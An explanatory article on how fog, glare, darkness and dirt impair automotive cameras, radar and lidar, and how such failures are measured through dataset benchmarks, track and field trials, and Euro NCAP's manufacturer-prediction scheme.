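# Testing AI perception in bad weather, glare and darkness: independent field trials and vendor benchmarks

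## How weather, glare and darkness impair cameras, radar and lidar

A perception system is the part of a machine that turns sensor signals into a list of the things around it, such as a car ahead, a pedestrian at the kerb or the edge of the lane. It consists of sensors (cameras, radar, lidar or a combination) and software, now mostly neural networks, that detects and classifies objects in their signals. Many new cars use one for emergency braking and driver assistance. Robotaxis depend on theirs entirely, and farms, mines and railways use similar systems.

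Most published scores for AI perception systems measure performance in ordinary conditions. From a good score, a regulator or buyer can't tell how a system will perform when the sun sits just above the road, or on an unlit road in the rain. Crashes can reveal such failures, but only once the system is in use. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), a report by the US road-safety regulator, lists nine incidents, one of them fatal, involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras alone. Incident reports prompted the investigation, and by then an estimated 2.4 million cars had the software. Finding such failures earlier requires deliberate testing, and the choice of tests depends on which conditions impair each sensor and how.

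### Cameras: too little light, or too much

A camera has no light source of its own. Each pixel measures the light that reaches it during an exposure, and the software looks for patterns in how brightness varies between pixels.

In darkness a camera collects fewer photons, which makes its image noisier. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them on average fluctuates by about the square root of N. The fluctuation is 1% of the signal at 10,000 photons and 10% at 100, which may exceed the difference in brightness between a pedestrian in a dark coat and the hedge behind. A longer exposure collects more light but adds blur. A car at 50 km/h moves nearly half a metre in a thirtieth of a second, so objects close to the side of the road smear across the picture. Amplifying the signal also amplifies the noise. Headlamps help where they point, but on a wet road the water reflects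 much of their light away from the car, so asphalt and lane paint both look dark while oncoming lamps leave long bright streaks.

Perez, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, tested a production-grade camera and radar on a track under several of these conditions. (Euro NCAP is the European programme that gives new cars their safety ratings. Its robustness layers are variations, such as darkness or clutter, added to its standard tests.) The researchers fixed both sensors to the same saloon car and checked every detection against satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm. At night the camera's detection rate dropped sharply and its estimates of distance and speed got worse, while darkness made no significant difference to the radar. Because they tested only one camera and one radar, the size of the drop is little guide to other models, but physics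 predicts that cameras will do worse in the dark.

Glare exposes a camera to too much light. A pixel saturates when it can hold no more charge, so the area around a low sun or an oncoming headlamp comes out uniformly white. Stray light also reflects inside the lens and off the windscreen, casting a pale veil, called flare, over parts of the image that have not saturated. Car cameras commonly combine short and long exposures to cope with a wide range of brightness. This works fairly well against saturation but much less well against flare, because the stray light mixes with the useful light before reaching the pixels.

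According to NHTSA, Tesla has said publicly that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates degradation from glare. Working from raw counts may well recover detail that ordinary image processing discards. But it cannot restore light that a saturated pixel did not record, and removing flare afterwards involves some guesswork. The claim needs testing on a car facing the real sun.

### Radar and lidar: sensors that bring their own signal

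Radar transmits radio waves and times their echoes. The shift in an echo's frequency gives the speed at which the object is approaching. Sunlight, headlamps and darkness do not affect these measurements, and fog affects them very little. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026) explain in *FogDrive*, a synthetic driving dataset with graded fog, that car radar at 77 GHz has a wavelength of about 4 mm, while fog droplets measure roughly 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre. Waves that much longer than the droplets pass through with negligible loss.

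However, radar gives only a coarse picture. *Enhancing Visual Perception in Foggy Conditions via Multiclass Fog Density Modeling* (2026) notes that it struggles with small or distant objects. *AD²* (2026), a study of attacks on driving systems, points out that metal returns a strong echo while wood is almost transparent to radar. A child standing between two parked cars is harder for radar to detect than a parked lorry.

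*AD²* also overstates the case when it calls radar's performance independent of light and weather. Fog droplets are tiny beside a 4 mm radar wave, but a raindrop can be a millimetre or more across, so the reason fog has little effect on radar does not apply to a downpour. Water and wet snow on the radar's cover also absorb the signal. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) is more careful, citing studies that found negligible effects on radar in fog and rain. But that work left its simulated radar undegraded because it lacked a validated physical model, and Panwar and colleagues did the same to avoid introducing an artefact. Both choices are defensible, but they mean that radar's steadiness in simulated bad weather is an assumption of the simulation rather than a finding.

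Like radar, lidar detects objects by their echoes, but it uses pulses of laser light, usually in the near infrared at a wavelength of 905 or 1,550 nanometres. A reflection that returns after 333 billionths of a second has come from 50 m away. The sensor repeats this measurement in many directions to build a three-dimensional cloud of points. Darkness does not impair lidar because it supplies its own light. However, dark surfaces return little of that light, and mirror-like surfaces, such as a wet road, reflect most of it away from the sensor.

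Fog badly impairs lidar. The droplets weaken the pulse on its way out and again on its way back, and they also reflect some of it, producing an echo from the fog itself. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says that sun glare, fog and dust, which impair Tesla's cameras, have little effect on radar or lidar. That is broadly right for glare but wrong for lidar in fog.

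*Fog-FWL* (Ikeda, Oishi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often fog causes lidar to lose an object's echo. A typical lidar keeps only the two or three strongest echoes in each direction and discards the rest of the signal. If the echoes from fog and other noise are stronger than a car's, the car is missing from the data before any detection software runs. The researchers parked one to three vehicles 10 to 20 m from a lidar they had built, blew machine-made fog in between, and recorded the whole returning signal over 7,527 frames. In the lightest fog, where objects kept at least 70% of their clear-air echo, the object was among the three strongest echoes for 87.1% of the rays aimed at it. In the densest fog, where less than 40% of the echo survived, that share fell to 34.9%. For a lidar that keeps only the single strongest echo, it was 11.6%.

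Those vehicles were close, and the fog was artificial and deliberately patchy, so the percentages will not carry over to a motorway in natural fog. The mechanism will still apply there, because later software cannot use an echo that the sensor has already discarded.

### The fog law

For a camera in daylight there is a simple rule for how much fog takes away, which the German meteorologist Harald Koschmieder worked out in 1924. WMO's *Measurement of Visibility*, a chapter of the World Meteorological Organization's guide to instruments, gives it in this form (with s for the guide's Greek sigma):

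C(d) = C₀ × exp(−s·d)

Here C₀ is the contrast between an object and its background seen from very close, C(d) is that contrast at a distance of d metres, and s is the extinction coefficient, which measures how strongly the air removes light per metre and is large in dense fog.

Meteorologists convert the extinction coefficient s into a distance called the meteorological optical range, V, at which 5% of a beam's light remains. Setting exp(−s·V) equal to 0.05 gives V = ln(20)/s, or about 3/s. Weather-station sensors estimate V from the weakening of a beam of light. The Met Office's *How we measure visibility* explains that this is approximately the same as visibility judged by contrast, but not identical. The 5% threshold is a convention. Koschmieder proposed 2%, which gives a visibility about 30% longer in the same fog, so "visibility 100 m" in a test report is ambiguous unless the reader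 knows the threshold.

In fog with a visibility V of 100 m, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5%, the extinction coefficient s is about 0.03 per metre. An object 50 m away then retains exp(−0.03 × 50) = exp(−1.5), or about 22%, of its contrast in a camera image. Lidar light crosses the fog twice, so the exponent doubles and the return from the same object falls to exp(−3), or about 5%, of its clear-air strength.

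| Distance, with V = 100 m | Contrast left for a camera | Return left for a lidar |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 47% | 22% |
| 50 m | 22% | 5% |
| 75 m | 11% | 1% |
| 100 m | 5% | 0.2% |

The table's columns measure different things, so they should not be read as a ranking. A lidar with spare power may still detect a reflective number plate when 5% of the return is left, whereas a camera with 22% of the contrast left may miss a pedestrian whose coat hardly stood out to begin with. Fog also adds light to a camera's image. At 50 m in this example, the fog adds 78% of its own brightness to every pixel, so a coat one tenth as bright as the fog looks about 80% as bright as the fog.

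The table also assumes that fog scatters the lidar's light and visible light equally, which is only roughly true. The WMO's definition is based on light from an incandescent lamp, weighted for the human eye, while car lidars use infrared. Simulations commonly calculate the strength of the fog's own echo from visibility using a fixed formula; *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026), for instance, uses 0.046 divided by the optical range. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) rejects a fixed relation, because two fogs with the same visibility but different droplet sizes send back different amounts of laser light. The two common lidar wavelengths may also perform differently in fog. *Polarisation multiplexing ring-cavity fibre laser for dual-comb generation* (2025) reports second-hand that a 905-nanometre unit reached up to 60%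 farther in fog than a 1,550-nanometre one, though the two units may have differed in more than wavelength.

Real fog is also uneven. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (2021), whose method Panwar and colleagues adopted, applies one extinction coefficient to a whole scene, but the fog that Ikeda and colleagues blew across their car park hid some parts of a vehicle and left others in view. At night the camera loses the advantage of using light that crosses the fog only once, because light from the car's headlamps must travel out and back, as a laser pulse does. The WMO advises more care with optical range when rain or snow reduces visibility.

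Despite those limits, the law is a useful check on a test. In the densest fog that Panwar and colleagues simulated, with V at 50 m, the lidar returned essentially nothing from beyond about 36 m. The formula puts the return at that distance at roughly 1.3% of its clear-air strength. An image detector trained only on clear scenes lost between 19% and 61% of its score as the simulated fog thickened.

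### Dirt, water and snow on the sensor

Fog reduces the contrast of distant objects more than that of near ones. Mud on the lens blocks the same share of light from everything behind it, regardless of distance, and remains after the weather clears. Because the mud is too close to be in focus, it appears as a soft, dim, low-contrast patch and seldom as a crisp black spot. A water drop bends light and distorts whatever is behind it.

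How much dirt and snow impair a sensor depends a good deal on where it is mounted. Wipers clean the windscreen in front of a camera mounted behind it, but a camera in the tailgate or a door mirror usually has nothing to clean it. Dirt impairs lidar windows much as it does camera lenses, and it can also reflect the pulse straight back into the receiver. A thin layer of dry dust on a plastic bumper has little effect on the radar behind it, but packed wet snow can greatly reduce the radar's range. Tests that begin with a clean car, as they generally do, don't measure these effects.

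### Missed, late, imagined, unnoticed

For anyone relying on the system, these physical effects cause four kinds of failure, and a test for one kind can easily miss the others.

The simplest error is a miss, when the system never detects an object that is present. The miss rate is the share of real objects that the system never detects.

A late detection can be as bad as a missed one. Most objects that fog or darkness hides at 80 m become detectable at some shorter distance, so a test that scores only whether the system eventually detected a pedestrian will give a late detection full marks. A car at 80 km/h travels 22 m every second, so whether the delay matters depends on how much distance is left to stop in.

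The system can also report something that isn't there. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* describes how, when fog returns a stronger echo than the real object, lidar records a phantom point nearer than the object. Enough phantom points close together can look like an obstacle, and a car that brakes hard for nothing endangers the one behind. Making a detector more sensitive helps it find more pedestrians in the dark but also produces more false detections, so a test that counts only misses will favour an oversensitive system.

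The last failure is in degradation detection, the system's ability to recognise that its sensing has worsened and to warn the driver or hand over control. A timely warning would limit the harm from a camera that has lost half its view. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD failed to recognise the conditions impairing its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the impact. In several of them, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis concluded that an updated version of its degradation detection might have affected three of the nine incidents. The investigation has since grown to 3.2 million vehicles, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026).

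Recognising a bad view seems to be hard for other kinds of software as well. *ObsDriveBench* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, which are general-purpose models that take in both pictures and text, with more than 13,000 multiple-choice questions about real driving recordings, many of them from fog, rain and snow. The models had limited ability to judge how observable an object was to the camera, the lidar or the radar. They still tended to choose cautious actions, often without identifying the source of the risk. The result is suggestive at most, because these models received the lidar and radar data as overhead pictures and the software in a production car is built differently.

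### Emergency braking, vendor benchmarks and independent trials

Many independent car tests concern automatic emergency braking (AEB), which applies the brakes when it predicts a collision. The sensors detect and track an object, and the software divides its distance by the closing speed to get the time left before impact. At 50 km/h, a stationary car 28 m ahead is about two seconds away. The system warns the driver when the time left falls below one threshold and brakes when it falls below a shorter one. Pedestrian AEB does the same for people on foot, who are smaller than cars, reflect less radar and can change direction in a step. Jalopnik reports that the United States will require AEB on light vehicles from 2029.

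Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is convenient to test because testers don't need access to the software. They can observe whether the car stops in time and, if it doesn't, measure the speed at which it hits the dummy. But braking depends on more than perception. Perez and colleagues stress that poor performance may come from the sensing or from the control logic that determines the car's response. A car that brakes late in the dark may have detected the pedestrian late, or its engineers may have tuned it to wait for a high-confidence detection.

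A vendor benchmark is a performance figure that the maker produces or supplies. It can come from the maker's own driving data, its own tests, or a public dataset it chose. The maker may report the figure honestly, but it also picked the conditions and the method, which can differ between companies. *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars* (2025) found that manufacturers use diverse methods to determine a lidar's nominal range, so 200 m on two data sheets may not mean the same thing.

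In an independent trial, a body that neither makes nor sells the system designs the test, runs it and reports the results. A laboratory is less independent if it runs a test the maker designed or lets the maker decide whether to publish. Some schemes combine independent evidence with the manufacturer's own. Under Euro NCAP's current rules, the manufacturer predicts how its car will perform across a grid of speeds and impact positions, and the assessors check a random selection of those predictions with physical tests.

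Independent trials of cars mostly take one of two forms. One is the track test, which uses a closed course, dummy targets and controlled speeds, often with a robot steering, so that a tester can repeat a run almost exactly and change one thing at a time. This makes it a good way to isolate the effect of darkness, but the results also depend on the dummies. Perez and colleagues did not vary the targets' appearance because they could not be sure that sensors trained on real people and cars would still recognise an altered dummy as a person or a car.

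A field trial tests the finished product where it will be used, on public roads or at a working site, with real drizzle, pedestrians and grime on the lens. But no two runs are alike, someone has to establish afterwards what was on the road, and a two-week trial may have no foggy mornings.

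## Scores on recorded driving data

Recorded data lets researchers test a detector in fog without waiting for a foggy day. Once a team has driven through fog with its sensors running and labeled every road user in the recording, anyone can run a detector on the same frames and compare its output with the labels. Much of the research on perception in bad weather relies on tests of this kind, and a vendor benchmark may use a public dataset too. The result is usually a single percentage, which takes several steps to calculate.

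### From labelled boxes to average precision

A person or a simulator draws a box around each object in each image and names its class, such as car or pedestrian. These labels are treated as correct. The detector then draws its own boxes on the same images and gives each one a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1.

To decide whether a predicted box matches a label, the scoring program divides the area the two boxes share by the total area they cover. This ratio is called the intersection over union (IoU), and a common threshold for a match is 0.5. Two boxes of the same size just meet this threshold if one is shifted sideways by a third of its width, because they share two-thirds of a box's area and together cover four-thirds. For lidar and radar, the program compares the boxes' footprints seen from above, or their volumes. Each label can match only one prediction, so a second box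 on the same car counts as a false detection.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a label, and recall is the share of labelled objects that the detector found. If the images contain 100 pedestrians and the detector draws 80 boxes, 60 of them correct, its precision is 75% and its recall is 60%. Its miss rate, the share of pedestrians it failed to find, is 40%.

Both figures depend on how confident the detector must be before a box counts. Average precision (AP) avoids choosing a cut-off. The program sorts the boxes from most to least confident and recalculates precision and recall after each one, which traces a curve. Gohari, Mehr and Eskandarian (2026), in *Real-World Perception for Autonomous Driving in Adverse Weather*, give the standard definition, the area under that curve:

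AP = ∫₀¹ P(R) dR

Here P(R) is the precision at recall R. Suppose there are four labelled cars and the detector's four boxes, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. Precision is 100% when the detector finds the first and second cars and 75% when it finds the third. It never finds the fourth, so that car counts as zero. The average precision is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0) / 4, or about 69%.

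Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the average precision scores for each class. Some researchers calculate it at an IoU threshold of 0.5. Others average it over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, which gives lower numbers, so scores from different studies are rarely comparable.

A car on the road has to run at a specific confidence setting. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that research on weather robustness usually reports average precision, not performance at a specified setting. Two detectors with the same average precision may miss quite different shares of pedestrians once their makers have fixed the setting.

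### What an average hides

Suppose 90% of a dataset's images are clear and 10% show rainy nights, and a detector finds 98% of the objects in the clear images and 60% in the rainy-night images. If every image holds about the same number of objects, the overall detection rate is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%. A buyer who sees only that figure can't tell this detector, which misses 40% of objects on rainy nights, from one that finds 94.2% of objects in all conditions.

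The average also gives developers an incentive to work on the wrong conditions. Raising the clear-weather rate from 98% to 99% adds 0.9 points overall. To gain as much from rainy nights, they would have to raise that rate from 60% to 69%, which is probably far harder. Average precision isn't exactly a weighted average of the scores for each condition, but common conditions dominate it in much the same way.

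Reporting each condition separately would solve this, provided that the dataset contains enough bad weather to score.

### Synthetic corruption and real bad weather

The best-known driving datasets were not designed to control weather conditions, as Panwar and colleagues note. KITTI, an influential benchmark from 2012, contains only clear conditions. nuScenes (2020) has 1,000 city scenes in varied weather and light, recorded from a car with six cameras, five radars and a lidar. Researchers who want results for each condition therefore either use software to corrupt clear recordings or make new recordings in bad weather.

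The first approach grew out of tests on ordinary photographs. In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published Common Corruptions, a set of 15 kinds of image corruption, including fog, snow, frost, blur and noise, each at five severities. Others soon applied them to street scenes. A later benchmark, KITTI-C, covers lidar as well as cameras and has 27 types of corruption, also at five severities, according to *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025).

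The severity levels in the older image benchmarks have no physical unit. *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* (2026) explains that software parameters define them and apply uniformly across images. "Fog, level 3" therefore does not correspond to a visibility in metres, and nobody can match it to the fog in a physical trial. Synthetic weather also does not always resemble the weather it is named after. In *A-BDD* (2024), which added rain, fog and sun glare to clear driving images, a weather-recognition program classified 46% of the images with the lightest synthetic rain as fog and only about 10% as rain.

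Newer synthetic fog follows the fog law. Panwar and colleagues' dataset, FogDrive, contains 666 simulated scenes, each in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m. Only the fog changes, so any fall in the score must come from the fog. The image detector trained only on clear scenes scored 69% in clear air and 27% in the densest fog, and its recall fell from 62% to 25%. The dataset has no labels for pedestrians or cyclists, and Panwar and colleagues advise checking any result against real fog.

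Datasets of real recordings avoid that doubt but are small. Foggy Driving has 101 images. ACDC, a widely used collection, has 4,006 images of fog, rain, snow and night. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* took 1,140 real fog images from Seeing Through Fog, a dataset recorded over some 10,000 km of driving in northern Europe. It used most of them for training, which left roughly 170 for the test. Foggy streets also tend to have fewer vehicles and pedestrians, so each image contains fewer objects to detect.

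In real recordings, other conditions change along with the weather, which can make fog appear to help lidar. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* tested a lidar detector on MAN TruckScenes, a set of real recordings from trucks. The detector scored 17.7% in clear or overcast weather and 25.8% in fog. The paper attributes the difference to the foggy frames all coming from highways, where there are fewer objects and fewer things to hide them. In the paper's simulated tests, which added fog to otherwise identical scenes, a lidar-only system's score fell from 70% to 36% in light traffic.

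### Results by condition

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five camera detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a large American dataset, then tested them without further training on 3,134 images from ACDC. Three of the detectors belong to the fast YOLO family. The other two are Faster R-CNN, which is slower and works in two stages, and DETR, which uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models. The table gives each detector's mAP on clear images, at an IoU of 0.5, and the share of that score it lost in each condition.

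| Detector | Clear score | Lost in fog | Lost in rain | Lost in snow | Lost at night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n (small) | 60% | 0% | 29% | 24% | 58% |
| YOLOv8m (medium) | 67% | 0.2% | 25% | 23% | 53% |
| YOLO11m (medium) | 68% | 0% | 24% | 24% | 54% |
| Faster R-CNN | 56% | 0% | 19% | 16% | 50% |
| DETR | 28% | 3% | 35% | 24% | 63% |

Every detector's score fell far more at night than in any other condition tested. DETR's scores deserve little weight because its clear-weather score of 28% suggests that its training went badly.

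The fog column is hard to trust. The clear and foggy images came from different datasets, with different cameras and roads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fog. The formula also counts any improvement as a loss of zero. The average over classes hides a 9% to 13% drop in pedestrian scores in fog, while bus scores rose. ACDC's foggy images contain only 23 buses, but the average gives each class equal weight, so those buses counted as much as 2,134 cars.

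In the night column, by contrast, small classes exaggerate the loss. Scores fell by 73% to 91% for buses and trucks, but the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks. Scores fell by 22% to 34% for cars and by 35% to 49% for pedestrians. These losses are still heavy, and they are a better guide than the totals because they are based on 2,000 cars and 829 people.

At night, YOLOv8m's recall for pedestrians fell from 54% to 32%, while its precision rose slightly, from 74% to 78%. It missed about two-thirds of the labelled pedestrians, but the boxes it drew were as reliable as before. Mahin and colleagues also compared the detectors' confidence scores with how often they were right. For the YOLO models, the two matched to within about two percentage points in every condition. But a missed pedestrian has no confidence score, so a safety monitor that used only those scores would not have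 detected the misses.

Mahin and colleagues rank the detectors by a Weather Robustness Index, which is the average bad-weather score divided by the clear-weather score. Faster R-CNN came first with 0.80, "moderately robust" on their scale, although it lost half its score at night. Like the overall average, the index can hide a large drop in a single condition.

Gohari and colleagues recorded everything with the same car, which removed one source of confusion. They drove four types of route in fog, rain, snow, direct sun, low light and no light, plus one route in good light. From each of these 25 combinations they labelled 30 images, for a total of 750 images and 3,169 objects. They tested a larger version of YOLOv8 and two heavier models, Co-DETR and SAM3, without adapting any of them to the recordings, and averaged the scores over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

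All three models did worst on the unlit highway, with scores of 13%, 26% and 27%. The researchers attribute this to the combination of darkness and motion blur. The scores differed far more in fog on the highway, where YOLOv8 scored 17% and SAM3 56%. One model may do badly in a condition that affects another much less, so a test on one product is a poor guide to how hard the condition is in general.

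Few datasets treat direct sun as a category. On the campus route, YOLOv8 and Co-DETR each scored 12 points lower in direct sun than in good light, while SAM3 scored 4 points higher. SAM3 also scored 69% in campus fog against 50% in good light, which no optical effect would explain. Thirty images contain about 130 objects on average, so the foggy sample may have contained easier ones. Differences of ten points between single scenarios are therefore weak evidence. The result on the unlit highway is stronger because it appears in three quite different models.

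### Whether synthetic scores predict real ones

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested whether models that score well on synthetic tests also score well in real weather. They studied segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a category such as road, car or person. All the models had been trained on Cityscapes, a dataset of mostly clear street scenes. The researchers ran them on Cityscapes images altered with the 15 Common Corruptions at the middle severity, and on real images from ACDC, then calculated how closely the two sets of scores correlated.

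Averaged over all corruptions, the correlation was 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. For individual conditions the results varied widely:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Changed brightness | Night | 0.27 |

A correlation of 0.35 means scores in synthetic fog account for only about 12% of the variation in scores in real fog. Synthetic frost predicted real fog better than synthetic fog did, which suggests that a corruption's name does not reliably indicate what it tests.

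Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the overall figure that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for relative comparisons, though they acknowledge the weak results for fog and night. This conclusion seems too generous. Some of the overall correlation probably exists because better models do better at everything. The synthetic version of night, the condition that most reduced the detectors' performance in Mahin's study, had almost no predictive value. A correlation also doesn't measure the size of a loss, since it could be perfect even if every model lost twice as much performance in real fog as in synthetic fog.

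These were the older corruptions, and fog based on physics may well do better, but looking more realistic doesn't prove that it does. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* asked 22 people to compare its fog with an earlier method's, and they preferred the new fog in 93% of 440 judgements. Detectors trained first on one of the synthetic fogs and then on real fog scored 27.2% with the new fog and 27.9% with the old, a difference within the variation between runs. The experiment used synthetic fog to train detectors, not to test them, so it doesn't show whether more realistic fog makes a better test. It does suggest that people and detectors rely on different features of an image.

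### K-Radar and the trouble with weather labels

Real recordings can be misleading even when their weather labels are correct. The K-Radar dataset has camera, lidar and radar data from 58 driving sequences, about 35,000 frames in total, sorted by weather from normal through fog, rain and sleet to heavy snow. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used it to find out when adding a camera helps a system that already has lidar and radar.

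All 13 system variants in the comparison scored higher in fog than in normal weather, a puzzling result. One of them, a lidar and radar detector called L4DR, scored 77% in normal weather, 90% in fog and 54% in heavy snow, measured on objects' footprints seen from above. Adding a camera raised scores in some kinds of bad weather and lowered them in others, with no clear pattern.

The weather labels did not capture how impaired the camera was, because rain in the air and rain running down the lens can carry the same label. Park and colleagues therefore re-sorted the 58 sequences by what the camera could see. They classed 21 as clean (an unobstructed image), 9 as noisy (snow, rain or fog obscuring the whole image) and 28 as mixed (only some regions visible).

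Training L4DR with a camera raised its score from 77.0% to 81.5% on the clean sequences but lowered it from 59.0% to 55.6% on the noisy ones. Adding a camera to a second detector, 3D-LRF, lowered its score on the noisy sequences from 39% to 25%. The scores fell because the software had learned to rely on the image and kept using it when it contained nothing useful. Park and colleagues then trained a version to estimate which parts of the image were reliable, which removed nearly all of the harm.

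The new sorting is also limited, as it covers only nine sequences. L4DR, which uses no camera, also scored 18 points lower on the noisy sequences than on the clean ones, probably because the weather impaired the lidar too or because the scenes were harder. Still, the results are a strong reason to record the state of the sensor alongside the weather.

ObsDriveBench, the multiple-choice test for vision-language models, also uses K-Radar. Yan and colleagues took about 1,300 test frames and labelled objects as fully, partly or not observable by each sensor. They tested 14 off-the-shelf models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model since superseded, was best at choosing the right observability level, scoring 54%, while OpenAI's older GPT-5 scored 44%. Gemini picked a suitably cautious action 99.8% of the time but correctly judged whether a planned path was safe only 72% of the time. A model that always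 chose caution might do about as well on the action task without understanding the scene.

Two details weaken the benchmark as evidence about weather. Gemini 3.1 Pro helped produce the answer key, which people then checked, so its lead may come partly from being scored against its own answers. The two best-known models also don't show the clear gap between normal and bad weather that Yan and colleagues report. On the observability questions, Gemini scored 56% in normal weather and 57% in fog, and GPT-5 scored 40% in normal weather and 54% in sleet. Both models appear to have trouble judging what a sensor can see, whatever the weather.

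### The case for datasets, and its limits

Datasets have three advantages over road tests. They are large, so Panwar and colleagues could score a detector on 7,188 frames at each fog density. They repeat exactly, so a change in the score comes from the software and not from a change in how a pedestrian walked. Every detector also faces the same frames, which makes comparisons fair. Panwar and colleagues compared two remedies for fog this way. In the densest fog, a detector trained on clear images scored 27%. Cleaning up the images first raised the score to 44% at best, while training the detector on fog raised it to 65%.

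Bad weather hides objects from the people who label them as well as from the detector. Gohari and colleagues labelled objects that a person could identify and left out those smaller than 20 by 20 pixels. The TruckScenes test counted only cars that had returned at least one lidar or radar point. A pedestrian whom neither the sensors nor the labellers could detect doesn't count as a miss, so scores on real bad weather may overstate the detector's performance. Simulated fog has an advantage here because its labels come from the clear version of the scene.

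A good score may not carry over to new sites either. Gohari and colleagues raised YOLOv8's average from 34% to 50% by retraining it on labels that SAM3 generated. They didn't train on the 750 test images, but the training images came from the same collection of drives, so part of the gain may come from training on the same roads and cameras. Manufacturers' private recordings may cover many more places, but outsiders usually can't rerun a test on them.

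Public datasets are also recorded with different sensors from those on the car being sold, and they contain no images taken through that car's windscreen, clean or dirty. Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Descriptor*, tried to fill part of this gap by adding synthetic dirt, water blur, scratches and sensor faults to nuScenes. Three perception models, each on a different task, lost between 14% and 28% of their scores. But the researchers judged the realism of the damage by eye, and they simulated fog or heavy rain by deleting lidar points at random, with the same probability at every distance, whereas real fog removes distant points first. They acknowledge that the results only approximate real degradation.

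Tests on recorded data can't measure late braking, because the recorded car can't respond to what the software detects. Per-frame scores can even hide a late detection. Suppose a pedestrian is in view for five seconds of video at ten frames a second, and the detector misses 20 of the 50 frames. Its recall is 60% whether the misses are scattered or all fall in the first two seconds. Tracking software can bridge scattered misses, but the car should have begun to slow down during those first two seconds.

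A dataset can't reveal failures in conditions it doesn't include. FogDrive has no rain or snow, and none of K-Radar's seven weather labels is for glare.

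## What manufacturers report and how it is checked

Carmakers have recordings that no public dataset contains, made through the windscreens of the models they sell, in whatever weather test drivers and owners have encountered. Outsiders rarely see these recordings. Under rules that Euro NCAP has applied since January 2026, manufacturers give it some of this evidence, along with predictions of how their cars will perform in its crash-avoidance tests. Euro NCAP's laboratories check a sample of those predictions on a track, but they do not run track checks on claims about rain, fog or low sun.

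### Predicting the result

Euro NCAP gives each car separate percentage scores for safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and safety after a crash. Emergency braking counts towards crash avoidance, which covers frontal collisions, lane departures and low-speed collisions. *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, written by Palao, Schram and colleagues on behalf of Euro NCAP and its test laboratories, explains how the points are divided. For frontal collisions and lane departures, about 80% of the points are for a standard range of tests, about 10% for an extended range with harder speeds and impact positions, and the remaining 10% for robustness layers. Low-speed tests will have no robustness layers until 2029.

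Each scenario is a grid. In one of them, the car follows another that brakes sharply. Until 2026 this scenario had four test cases. It now combines 11 speeds, from 30 to 130 km/h, with seven positions at which the two cars would collide, which makes 77 cells. Before testing begins, the manufacturer gives every cell a colour for the result it expects. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions Protocol* (2026) sets the colours by how fast the car is still going when it hits the target. These are the bands for a car that approaches a stationary one at 60 km/h:

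| Predicted colour | Speed at impact | Credit for the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No impact | 1 |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | 0.75 |
| Orange | 10 to 20 km/h | 0.5 |
| Brown | 20 to 30 km/h | 0.25 |
| Red | Over 30 km/h | 0 |

In the standard range, the score is the average credit multiplied by the points available. A manufacturer that predicts green in 30 cells and yellow in 10 would get (30 + 7.5) / 40, or about 94% of the points, if the checks confirm its predictions. In the extended range, every colour except red earns full credit.

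The manufacturer can base its predictions on simulations that meet Euro NCAP's requirements, or it can simply state the predictions. Euro NCAP calls this second option a self-claim and asks for no further evidence.

### Random checks on the track

Euro NCAP then picks cells at random, leaving out any that the manufacturer predicted would be red, and a laboratory runs those tests. Each scenario gets three to five verification tests in the standard range and two in the extended range. The laboratory allows a 2 km/h tolerance on impact speed. If the car still falls short of the prediction, the manufacturer may pay for two more runs, and the car must pass both.

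In a standard-range scenario, a manufacturer that relied on self-claims keeps its predicted score if the car passes all three tests. The score falls to 67% of the prediction if the car passes two, and to zero if it passes only one. A manufacturer that used simulation keeps a third of the predicted score if the car passes only one test.

Three tests cover very few of the grid's dozens of cells, but the penalties still mean that exaggerating lowers a manufacturer's expected score. Suppose a manufacturer claims green everywhere when a fifth of the cells are really red, and the red cells fail every time. The chance that none of the three tests lands on a red cell is 0.8³, or 51%, and the chance that exactly one does is 38%. The expected score is therefore 0.51 × 100% + 0.38 × 67%, or about 77%, while an honest prediction would have scored 80%. If the manufacturer overstates a share p of the cells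 in this way, its expected score is (1 − p)(1 − p²), which is always less than the honest score of 1 − p. The loss is larger when the manufacturer exaggerates by only one colour, because an honest prediction would have scored 95% if the bad cells were really yellow.

The scheme works by making honesty the better strategy on average, so it doesn't need to catch every false claim. In this example, it would miss the exaggeration about half the time.

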